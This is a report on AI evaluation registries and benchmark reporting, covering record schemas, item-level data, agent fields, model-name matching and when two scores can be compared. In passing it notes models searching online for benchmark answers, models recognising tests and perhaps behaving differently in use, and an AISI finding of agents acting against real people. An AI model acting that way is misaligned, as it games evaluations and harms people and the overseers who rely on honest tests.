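Batzner and colleagues require only seven fields or blocks at the top level of a record and four in each result, and a contributor who doesn't know the harness can enter "unknown". The argument for requiring so little is that a registry of existing results has to accept them as they are. The tester may have moved on or deleted the logs, and even a score with no other details shows that somebody tested the model.

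Batzner and colleagues calculated how often the records contain each detail, giving each of the 31 formats equal weight. The rate was 100% for the model's name, 96% for a link to the source or dataset, and 77% for a metric identifier. It was only 30% for the sample count, 27% for the platform, and 23% each for temperature and maximum output length.

Only about 1% of the runs list a platform. If the maintainers had required one, they would have lost fewer than the other 99%, because the schema puts the software for locally run models in a different field and some contributors would have looked up the platform if they had to. But nobody can look up the temperature used for a score in an old table if the tester didn't record it.

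The case for a full checklist is that a score without its settings is weak evidence for almost any decision. If most records have gaps, readers may stop noticing them, and contributors have little reason to fill in optional fields. Some of the schema's users want stricter rules. One commenter asked for a required field on how the tester accessed the model, with a link to the weights (the files that make up the model) if they are public.

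The platform field shows the problem with loose rules. It is blank in 184,929 runs and marked "unknown" in another 42,260, and nothing in the data explains the difference. A blank temperature is just as ambiguous, since the source may not have reported it, the tester may have kept the default, or the model may not let users change it. Commenters were still debating in July whether "unknown" is a suitable entry for every kind of field. Using separate codes for "not reported", "default" and "not applicable" would take contributors almost no extra effort.

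A registry could accept copied scores with missing details but require anyone who submits their own run to report the platform, the sampling settings and the limits. Harnesses usually log most of this information, so the extra work should be small.

STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, offers a way to handle incomplete results. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and includes a three-page template with examples of good reporting. AI developers can use it to present their results, and outsiders can use it to grade reports on whether they give enough detail to judge how rigorous the tests were. A registry could grade its records in a similar way and let readers hide those below a chosen grade. It would probably need several checklists, since a good one for tests of biological knowledge would miss much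 of what matters in a coding benchmark.

### The case for keeping every answer

An overall score can hide faults that are visible in the individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the items, test conditions, responses and item scores alongside the overall score whenever law and ethics allow. The researchers who proposed this built OpenEval to show that it is feasible. OpenEval holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

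Every Eval Ever has one record per run, with the answers in an optional attachment. OpenEval has one entry per test item, with all the models' responses to it. The sample entry on OpenEval's home page is a conversation from WildBench, a set of real user requests. The entry keeps the original conversation separate from the exact text that the tester sent to the model, because testers often add examples or instructions. The sample response is from Gemini 3 Pro Preview at temperature 0, with a limit of 12,000 output tokens. GPT-4o graded it against a checklist and gave it 0.78. The entry includes the checklist, so a reader who doubts the score can grade the response again.

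The OpenEval team used two standard measures from educational testing to look for bad items:

difficulty index of an item = average share of the maximum score that models achieve on it

discrimination of an item = correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the other items

A higher difficulty index means an easier item, despite the name. High discrimination means models that do well on the rest of the test tend to get the item right. One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on those two. Possible reasons include an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, so a benchmark's owner would want to check such items by hand.

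The team then compared 567 MMLU items with 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a successor meant to be harder and less noisy. Sixty-six models from before November 2023 answered the MMLU items, and 72 models from after June 2024 answered the MMLU-Pro items. A smaller share of the MMLU-Pro items had low discrimination, but many were already very easy for the newer models. The difference in discrimination may partly reflect the different groups of models. The MMLU-Pro estimates seem stable, since they barely changed when the team resampled from a larger pool of 122 models. Still, many models share training data or descend from one another, so 122 models provide less evidence than 122 independent test-takers would.

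One task in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests, asks what animals are afraid of. An item might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. Grouping the items by how models performed on them produced groups that largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 items with the answer "wolf" fell into another. An overall score could not have shown this pattern, which suggests that the scores depend partly on which animals a model tends to name and not only on its ability to reason.

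A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro suggested that kinds of reasoning explain the differences between models better than school subjects do. This finding is more tentative because GPT-5 proposed the group labels, which the researchers then revised.

Publishing every item could also make contamination worse. The OpenEval team replies that outsiders need item-level evidence to investigate suspicious scores, and that developers can only filter out test items they know about. The second point applies only to developers who want to avoid contamination. The team also suggests holding some items back, restricting access to registered researchers or releasing the data after a delay, but says nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work. ISED is more pessimistic and thinks that only withholding a large share of a test set can reduce the risk substantially. If a registry stored only a hash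 and a score for each item, readers could still calculate each item's difficulty and discrimination, but they couldn't check the answers.

The other common objection is the extra work for evaluators. The team's reply to this one is more convincing, because any test run already produces the answers. Evaluators then only have to convert, check and upload them, and shared software can do part of this. The team accepts that somebody also has to pay for storage and coordinate the contributors, which falls more on the registry than on each evaluator.

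### Extra fields for agents

The scaffold can change an agent's cost as well as its score, as Batzner and colleagues show with HAL's results on CORE-Bench Hard:

| | CORE-Agent scaffold | Claude Code scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |

Opus 4.5 cost less than Opus 4.1 with both scaffolds, but it scored higher only with Claude Code. Without a field for the scaffold, a registry would show two different scores for each model and no reason for the difference.

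Scaffolds can also differ in cost and speed even when their scores are the same. On CocoaBench, another agent test, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both the Codex and the OpenClaw scaffolds. Codex cost $111 in total and took about 378 seconds per task, while OpenClaw cost $166 and took 502 seconds.

The network's document leaves agent tests out of its scope and refers evaluators to other guidance. Judging from the results above and the problems that evaluators have reported, an agent record should include at least:

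- the scaffold and its version;
- the tools available to the agent, and whether it had internet access, since some models have searched for benchmark answers online;
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and money;
- the number of attempts at each task, and how the evaluator combined them;
- the tokens used as well as the cost, because prices change;
- whether anyone checked the transcripts for cheating, and how.

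The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score substantially. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If the evaluator allows three independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Storing the result of each attempt also shows whether the agent succeeds consistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents research on agent reliability and argues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge agents. Two agents could both average 50%, one by solving the same half of the tasks every time and the other by solving every task half the time. A hospital would probably want to treat them very differently.

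Every Eval Ever can already hold much of this. For tests run in Inspect, its converter copies the tools, limits, and sandbox and retry settings from the log, and the item-level file can store every tool call. The schema doesn't yet support systems that pass work between several models, but the maintainers plan to add this when they make it more modular.

### Findings without a score

Every Eval Ever requires a score for each result. The schema can store grades, for example by turning "low", "medium" and "high" into 1, 2 and 3 and keeping the labels. This doesn't work for a finding that has no grade, such as AISI's in July 2026 that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. If that finding were entered as a 1, someone could average it with other results.

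A registry could have a second type of record for such findings, with the same source, model and configuration blocks but a short written statement in place of the score. For the AISI incident, the statement should follow AISI's own wording and link to its report. The record should also include what the evaluators were testing, how they found the problem and how many runs they checked, because a problem in one transcript out of a thousand means something different from a problem in half of them. Anyone who looked up the model would then find the incident next to its scores.

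Some written findings belong with a particular score. For example, when a model's output shows that it has recognised a test, the network recommends that evaluators report this with the result, because the model might behave differently in real use. A text field attached to the result would be enough to record this.

Human uplift studies produce numbers, but a schema designed for benchmarks fits them badly. A record would need to describe the participants, the task, what the comparison group could use, and the difference between the groups with its uncertainty. Official guidance on these studies is only now arriving. NIST announced a first draft on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI). Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so a registry that adds fields for uplift studies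 now should expect to revise them.

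## Collecting results, matching names and showing them to readers

A schema sets out where each detail of a result belongs, but someone still has to find the results, copy them in, work out which names refer to the same model, and display everything in a form readers can use. GPT-4o's score of 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, from Stanford's HELM, went through all of these steps.

### From the source to a record

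The score came from a data file behind one of HELM's leaderboards. A script copied it into an Every Eval Ever record, together with GPT-4o's scores on four other benchmarks and the mean of all five. The record, which Reuel and colleagues reproduce, lists HELM as the harness but lists both HELM's version and the platform that served the model as "unknown".

A registry gets better records by converting HELM's logs than by using its leaderboards, because the logs hold much more. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for three harnesses, including HELM. HELM spreads each run over four or five files, and the converter takes the prompts and answers from one, the item scores from another and the run's specification from a third. If the optional file of overall statistics is missing, the record may lack an overall score.

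The LM Evaluation Harness labels a score with a pair of terms such as `exact_match,none`, where the second term is the filter that extracted the model's answer. It stores the standard error as a separate entry. The converter splits the labels and attaches each standard error to its score. When an item has no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer wrong. This is risky because an item that the harness failed to score then looks like one that the model got wrong.

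The converter for Inspect can replace the model name the tester typed with a more precise one. If the log shows which version of the model responded, `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` may become `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`.

Contributors have also written scripts that scrape 15 public leaderboards and collections of results. These scripts can only collect what each site publishes. The SWE-bench Verified script collects the share of 500 software bugs that each submission fixed and some details of the agent. The script for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for coding agents, collects each accuracy score and its standard error. The ARC Prize script also tidies up the leaderboard's informal model names, while the SciArena script leaves most names unchanged.

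Results are harder to collect from papers, because there is no log or data file to convert and each paper lays out its results in its own way. Many papers also lack details a registry needs. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) audited 55 papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% gave no information about controls for randomness.

Whatever the source, the contributor submits the records as a pull request. The validation program checks each record's fields and whether any files it mentions exist. Contributors can run most of these checks on their own computers before submitting. A maintainer then reviews the submission and merges it.

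Automatic validation catches badly formed records, but it does not show whether a score is right. The HELM records for the Pythia models contained empty answers, yet every item had a valid zero in the right field.

### What the mix of sources does to coverage

In May 2026, 162,616 of Every Eval Ever's runs (71%) had come through alphaXiv. Another 12% came from Hugging Face's retired leaderboard, and the remaining 17% came from 25 other sources.

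Papers are the database's largest source, and they cover thousands of uncommon models and benchmarks that no leaderboard does. The 25 most popular benchmarks account for only about a quarter of all results. But papers take time to write, and researchers often keep older models for comparison, so the results include many older models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1,050 runs between them, more than twice as many as GPT-5. Papers would therefore probably be of little help to a hospital choosing among current models.

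The source field is also less informative for these runs because it gives alphaXiv instead of the research group, so two scores with the same source may come from unrelated laboratories. A paper that introduces a new model usually reports scores for competing models too, so a single table can mix first-party and third-party results. Whoever extracts the table has to label each row separately.

### Matching names

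Every Eval Ever stores model names largely as it receives them. Its list of the most frequently tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Combining the two entries would move the model from seventh place to second, three runs ahead of GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice, with 568 runs and 431. The "24 most frequently evaluated systems" in the paper by Batzner and colleagues are therefore 22, and the database's total of 22,235 models probably counts many others more than once.

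Evaluation Cards has to merge such names before it can compare anything. Its software tries four steps in order:

1. It looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases.
2. It looks again, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. The two spellings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet match here.
3. It removes endings on a short list, such as those that mark compressed copies of a model, and tries again.
4. If nothing matches, it keeps the name as it is and puts it forward for a person to review.

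Reuel and colleagues give the example of one model that appears as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` and "OpenAI GPT-4". The first and third are only different ways of writing the name, but 0613 identifies the version from June 2023. That is one of the two versions whose accuracy on prime numbers differed so much, so merging all three names completely would hide that difference. The software files versions under one model and records the version in a separate field. For the HELM score, it filed `openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20` under `openai/gpt-4o`, stored the date separately and kept the original name. Readers can then look up GPT-4o in general or that version alone.

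Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type by hand. The software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all three right for one result would be:

0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 ≈ 0.66

The true share is probably higher, because the sample weighted rare and common names equally, and common names should be easier to match. But the team had refined its rules on the same data, so the rules may do worse on new sources.

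Both kinds of matching error distort comparisons. If the software splits one benchmark into two, independent results for the same model no longer appear together. If it merges two different things, it creates a false disagreement. For example, the site listed two MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two testers may well have run different models.

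Organisation names need matching too. The source list in Every Eval Ever includes both "Allen Institute for AI" and "Ai2", which are the same institute. A registry that counted them separately could present two results from one institute as independent confirmation of each other.

### Five levels for one score

Even with the right names, "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" is ambiguous, because MATH has several versions and subject areas. Evaluation Cards gives each score a path with five levels:

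| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named bundle of benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The levels also help to separate averages from the scores behind them. The software converted the HELM record into six results and labelled the mean as a summary, which keeps it out of site-wide averages. This solves the problem of the user who could not tell HELM's averages from its benchmark scores.

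HELM calls its MMLU-Pro metric "COT correct", meaning that the model reasons step by step before it answers. The software keeps this name instead of changing it to "accuracy", which preserves a real difference in method. However, the site's check for disagreement only compares scores with the same metric, so it would not compare HELM's 71.3% with another tester's plain accuracy.

The scheme is not settled yet. Reuel and colleagues treat MMLU-Pro as a benchmark, but the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* uses it as an example of a composite, and the processed HELM record lists HELM as the family. Families also vary greatly in size. In November 2026, aiXamine had 311 benchmarks while many families had only one, so a plain average over benchmarks would give aiXamine 311 times the weight of a family with one.

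The software can attach the description of a full benchmark to a score on one of its subsets. One record gives Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 84.34% (167 ÷ 198) on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, but the attached description is for the full GPQA benchmark, which has 448. A margin of error calculated from 448 questions would be too small.

### Duplicates, corrections and retractions

Every Eval Ever keeps all runs, including apparent duplicates. The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7% and 48.8%, are both valid because they come from different harnesses. If a third contributor submitted a score for the same model without naming the harness, nobody could tell whether it repeated one of the first two or came from a new run, so deleting it might destroy information. The validator warns about records with the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator but accepts them.

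Anyone who analyses the data must decide what counts as a duplicate, and Batzner and colleagues plan to publish code for the most common definitions. Copied scores are a harder problem. LLM Stats, one of the sources, gathers scores for many benchmarks, so a developer's own figure could enter the database both from the developer's paper and from LLM Stats. One test would then look like two tests with the same result.

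Contributors can't edit a record once it is in the database, because changing a score would undermine earlier analyses that used it. Batzner and colleagues propose other ways to deal with errors:

- For a minor mistake, such as a misspelt identifier, someone adds a corrected record. The old one gets a `superseded_by` field that points to the new one, and the new one gets a `preceded_by` field that points back.
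- For a record that rests on faulty data, the maintainers add a retraction flag and a short reason, but leave the record in place.
- If people disagree about a record that is not clearly wrong, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and link to the discussion.

As of June 2026 no dispute had arisen, so nobody knows how well this works in practice. A program that ignores the flags will use retracted scores along with the others. The disputed flag is especially easy to miss because it goes in the free-form `additional_details` field. Leaving retracted records out of the standard download, with an option to include them, would protect careless users without breaking old analyses.

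The Evaluation Cards site records changes in dated snapshots. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, it makes no retroactive edits and publishes corrections as new versions. A hospital that quotes a figure from the site should therefore include the snapshot date. The coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* invites anyone who finds a wrong or missing number to report it with a source.

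### What Evaluation Cards shows

Evaluation Cards, a site that Reuel and colleagues described in a June 2026 paper, combines the records in Every Eval Ever with model release dates and sizes and with Auto-BenchmarkCards, which are benchmark descriptions that a language model writes from papers and dataset pages. The software rebuilds everything daily. In May this took under 20 minutes on a small server, so running the site costs very little compared with running tests.

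For each result, the site computes four signals. The table gives the rules and the main findings from the June paper.

| Signal | What the software checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum output length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents | 96.5% of 50,461 results lack at least one |
| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry | The median benchmark scores 10.7% |
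| Provenance | Who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and which risks the benchmark relates to | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have one reporter |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale | 7.2% or 51.9% of cases with several reporters, depending on how one counts |

The site does not turn the signals into grades. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers might still present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when it only shows that someone filled in the fields.

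Readers can switch between two modes. The default summary mode is for policy readers and others without technical training. If the settings are missing, it displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The research mode lists the missing fields by name. When scores disagree, it gives the size of the gap and the settings that differ, such as temperature.

The summary mode can hide disagreement because, when a model has several results on a benchmark, it shows the median and uses it to rank the model against others. For LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, the median would be 56.25%, a score nobody has measured. The coalition's principles include never estimating a score and never silently merging first-party and third-party results, and a median is hard to reconcile with either. Showing the range next to the median, as the research mode does, would be an easy improvement.

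The team based the modes on 12 interviews held between February and April 2026 (the paper gives the number as ten elsewhere). The team asked participants what decisions they try to make using evaluation results, and had them think aloud while trying the site. The head of policy at a non-profit said "it's huge" how much time the site saved, but the team had recruited participants through its own contacts, and seven of the 12 were in North America. The team has not yet run a systematic usability study, so it is unclear whether the site helps readers make better decisions.

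The hospital would also have trouble because the June paper's 18 benchmark categories include law and finance but not medicine. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first assigned the categories from the benchmarks' names alone. It put PathMCQA, a pathology test, under commonsense and applied reasoning, and JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade answers, under law. Reviewers corrected both, and PathMCQA now counts as natural science and knowledge.

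### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the four signals to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, far fewer than Every Eval Ever held a month earlier. Their findings therefore cover only part of the database.

The output limit was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked the plan and the limits. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, only 11 included both the output limit and the temperature.

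Both these figures and the rules behind them have since changed. The home page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, put the share of results with an undisclosed item at 78% in November, down from 96.5% in June. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* now lists eight setup items instead of two to five fields, and a record can satisfy most of them by filling in any one of several fields. Multiple-choice tests that score a model by the probability it gives each option no longer need a temperature or an output limit. The collection has also grown since June. Given these changes, the drop is poor evidence that testers have started to report more.

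The new rules have a loophole. The check skips items that apply only to agents or reasoning models if nothing in the record indicates that the run involved either, so a tester who leaves out the scaffold may face fewer checks than one who reports it.

The median completeness score of 10.7% equals three of the 28 fields. It reflects the site's own coverage more than the benchmarks themselves, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written description. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A low-scoring benchmark may be thoroughly documented in a paper that the software has not yet processed. The highest possible score for now seems to be 93%, because two of the 28 fields were empty for every benchmark.

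The provenance figures also depend on what the site has collected, so a benchmark can appear to have only first-party results because nobody has added the independent ones. First-party results with no independent counterpart were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. FrontierMath, for example, had only first-party results for GPT-5, but Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark and runs models on it, was not among the 27 sources in Every Eval Ever in May.

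The two figures for disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%, come from the same data. About 900 pairs of model and benchmark had more than one reporter. In 7.2% of those pairs, or about 65, the reporters' scores differed by more than 5% of the scale on at least one metric. The 51.9% figure covers only the 181 cases where different organisations had reported scores on the same metric, which the software could compare directly. In 94 of those cases, the gap was above 5%.

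The software made 181 comparisons, which cover at most 181 pairs, so it had nothing to compare for at least 700 of the 900. The lower figure in effect counts all of those as agreement. Among the pairs the software could check, at least 65 out of 181, or 36%, disagreed. This higher figure is the better guide for a reader with two directly comparable scores.

Still, 51.9% probably overstates how often careful testers disagree. Some gaps will come from names the software matched wrongly, as may have happened with Llama 3.2. The 5% threshold also doesn't allow for chance, so two runs of a short test can cross it even with identical setups. In November the site reported that scores from different parties diverged in 21% of cases, and scores from different setups diverged in 475 of 2,761 groups (17%).

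## Deciding whether two scores on the same test can be compared

A gap between two scores can come from the models, from the way the testers ran the test, or from luck. This is true both when two testers disagree about one model and when a single table ranks two models. A reader can look for the cause by asking five questions in order:

1. Did both runs use the same items?
2. Did both testers score the answers in the same way?
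3. Which version of each model did they test, and through which provider or software?
4. Did both testers have the same elicitation goal, either one setup for every model or the best setup for each?
5. Is the gap larger than chance would often produce?

Whether chance could explain the gap is the last question because a statistical test cannot make up for a failure on the first four. With enough items, the gap will be statistically significant even if it comes only from a difference in grading. If the records don't answer one of the first four questions, the gap is unexplained, and the reader should ask the testers or drop the comparison.

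### The same items

A matching benchmark name and item count are weak evidence that two runs used the same items. When Batzner and colleagues compared their HELM reruns with the official records, they could match the items in 39 of the 42 pairs of runs. The other three all came from Entity-Matching, a test that uses pairs of product listings. Its item numbers all matched, but none of the hashes did.

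HELM builds a table of candidate product pairs and then draws 1,000 rows using a fixed random seed. The seed determines which row positions are drawn, but not which products are in those rows. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data-processing library, put the rows in a different order, so a tester could follow the recipe exactly and still run a different test. With the older version installed, the same recipe produced the official examples again.

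Hashes of the items catch this problem, but they can also differ when the items are the same. For HELM records, Every Eval Ever computes the hash from the full prompt plus the correct answer, so the hashes will differ if two harnesses word the same question differently. A mismatch between harnesses may therefore reflect only the wording, though a mismatch within one harness is good evidence that the items differ. The LM Evaluation Harness avoids this confusion by storing separate hashes for the question and the prompt, and a registry could ask for both.

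Items can also disappear from a benchmark after scores are published. Princeton's team removed one of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard because a dataset it needed was no longer online. One task is worth only about 2 points here, but a record should still show whether a score is out of 45 or 44.

### The same scoring

LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, come from a 2023 dispute over why the LLaMA models scored far lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three programs that ran the same MMLU questions but scored the answers differently.

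The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The model scores a point if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, even if another word is more probable. HELM compares probabilities across the model's whole vocabulary, so the model scores only if the correct letter is the most probable next word. The version of the LM Evaluation Harness used at the time compared the probabilities of the complete answers, meaning each letter followed by the text of the option. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

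| Model | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8% | 35.0% | 25.4% |

A registry could not have fixed this with a correction factor, because the Harness lowered the scores of the strong models, raised those of the weak ones, and changed the ranking. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon-40B by 6.6 points on HELM but lost to it by 3.9 points on the Harness.

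The name of the harness is not always enough to identify the scoring rule. Volunteers later rewrote the LM Evaluation Harness's MMLU test to match the original MMLU code, so two records that both name this harness could differ by about 15 points for LLaMA 65B. A reader would need the version number to see why. If the version is entered as "unknown", the reader can't tell whether the two records used the same scoring rule.

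Perplexity is a simpler case because the number of tokens per word exactly links the per-token and per-word figures, which are 5.47 and 8.79 for Llama-2-7B:

word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(tokens ÷ words)

The published figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. A registry that stored both the token and word counts could convert between per-token and per-word measures.

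Researchers who compress models often report perplexity per token. This is suitable for comparing a model with its own compressed copy, because both split text into the same tokens, but less suitable for comparing models that split text differently. OPT-6.7B's perplexity is about twice Llama-2-7B's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word, and the per-word comparison is fairer. The worst mistake would be to compare a compressed copy's word perplexity with the original's token perplexity, which would make compression appear to have done great damage.

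Graders can also treat models differently within one leaderboard. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the automatic grader rejected valid answers from Claude Opus 4.5 on eight tasks, for example because of tiny rounding differences. After checking the answers by hand, the Princeton team raised the score from 77.8% to 95.5%, which is probably the better estimate of what Opus 4.5 can do on these tasks. But the other entries on the leaderboard still have their automatic scores, so 77.8% is the score to use when ranking Opus 4.5 against them. The errors had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents solved only around 20% of the tasks when the team built the benchmark. Such mistakes lower the scores of strong agents most, since weak ones seldom produce a valid answer for the grader to reject.

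### The same model, reached in the same way

When two testers get different scores for one model, the scores can be compared only if both tested the same version. To compare two models, the reader needs to know exactly which version of each was tested. GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers changed between versions, which shows how much the version can matter.

The service or software used to run a model can matter as much as the settings. The empty answers in HELM's records for Pythia-6.9B were the largest disagreement among the matched items in the reruns. HELM's official run had sent the questions to Together, a model-hosting company, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on local machines. Both runs had the same settings, including a temperature of 0 and a limit of 20 tokens, so comparing the settings would not have shown any difference between them.

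After the team explained the big disagreements, some remained, mostly for Pythia-6.9B. The answers themselves had changed, but there was not enough evidence to tell whether the cause was the precision of the calculations, the way the software split the text, or something else in the serving software.

Two scores can also differ because of the software between the tester and the provider. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM, a tool that lets one program call many companies' models, did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first. A change to OpenAI's interface also broke several scaffolds. A scaffold can fail without an error message, and the model then gets a low score because of a software fault.

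The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests that evaluators try a few items before the full run and check whether the results are roughly in line with published scores, including the developer's. This should catch a badly broken service, but it carries a risk that the guidance does not discuss. If evaluators investigate only the scores that look too low, they will correct errors that hurt a model and keep errors that help it, and independent results will drift towards the developer's own.

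### Identical setups or the best setup for each model

The network advises evaluators always to grade every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. The right prompts and settings for obtaining those answers depend on what the evaluator wants to learn.

Identical setups suit readers who will use every model with the same setup. A hospital that doesn't plan to rewrite the prompts in its records software for each new model wants to know which model does best with the existing prompts. Researchers also need identical setups to attribute an improvement to the model alone. Testing each model with its own best setup is better for finding out the most it can do. A regulator worried about hacking needs this kind of test, because it should assume that an attacker will try more than one prompt. So does a buyer willing to rebuild its software around the chosen model.

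The two approaches can give opposite answers without either being wrong. On CORE-Bench Hard with the CORE-Agent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 beat the newer Opus 4.5 by 51.1% to 42.2%. When each model uses its better scaffold, Opus 4.5 wins by 77.8% to 51.1%.

*CocoaBench* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 153 everyday digital tasks, such as shopping and research. It reports results for complete products, such as OpenAI's Codex, and for six models all run with the paper's own simple scaffold, Cocoa-Agent.

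| Model | Cocoa-Agent | OpenClaw | The developer's own coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 45.1% | 45.1% (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 34.0% | 25.5% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | not tested | not tested |

With Cocoa-Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost twice as high as Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 with OpenClaw scored higher than Gemini did with Cocoa-Agent, but that compares Sonnet's best known setup with a basic one for Gemini. The table doesn't show which of the two would score higher if both had their best setups. GPT-5.4 came first in both kinds of comparison.

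The scaffold also changes the cost of running a model. GPT-5.4 cost $2.31 per task with Cocoa-Agent, about three times as much as with Codex, although it was less accurate with Cocoa-Agent than with either of the other two scaffolds.

The Princeton team planned HAL on the assumption that it could use one scaffold for every model, but the Opus 4.5 result made it doubt this. One possible explanation it offers is that developers increasingly tune models to work with their own scaffolds. Another is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models but hold back stronger ones. Sonnet 4 also scored higher with Claude Code (47%, up from 33%), as did Sonnet 4.5 (62%, up from 44%). On Princeton's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Sonnet 4.5's 44% run is labeled as using a high reasoning setting and its 62% run is not, so the scaffold may not be the only difference between them.

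A developer's scaffold does not always help. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's scaffolds, one of which simply lets the model act, see the result and act again. Neither product seemed to do better than METR's scaffolds with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. The result on CORE-Bench Hard may have differed because of the tasks or the quality of the scaffold that Claude Code replaced.

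A higher reasoning setting does not guarantee a better score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21. On a test of using websites, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with the other. An evaluator who wants each model's best result therefore has to try several setups, and the result will depend on how many they try. If they spend a week tuning one model and an afternoon tuning its rival, the gap between the scores will partly reflect the difference in tuning time. Giving each model the same number of attempts on the same tuning items reduces this problem.

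Comparisons can be unfair even when every model gets the same setup. AssistantBench, a test of finding information on the web, tells agents not to guess. Some models, including Opus 4.1, followed this so cautiously that they gave no answer even after finding enough information, so the instruction lowered their scores more than those of other models.

A registry has to record whether the tester meant to hold conditions constant or get the best result, because no other field shows it. The record for Opus 4.5's 42.2% would list the same scaffold, model and settings whether the score came from deliberately fixed conditions or a failed attempt at the best result. For each result, the registry needs to record the tester's goal, how many setups the tester tried and who chose the final one. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a rerun of MMLU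 that used the same prompts for every model except Claude, so a single label of "identical setup" for the whole leaderboard would have been wrong for Claude.

### How much of the gap is chance

If two scores pass the first four checks, the remaining question is whether the gap could be luck. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the 95% interval of 74% to 89% in ISED's example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly:

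interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.83), n is the number of items (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a competing model that scores 87%, the interval is 79% to 92%.

A reader who wants to compare the two models needs the uncertainty of the gap itself:

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For scores of 83 and 87 out of 100, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points. Multiplied by 1.96, that gives a 95% margin of 9.9 points. The true gap could be anywhere from about 6 points in favour of the first model to 14 points in favour of the second, so the test has not shown which model is better.

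With 1,000 items and the same percentages, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the margin to 3.1. The second model's lead is then between 0.9 and 7.1 points, so that model is probably better, though perhaps not by much.

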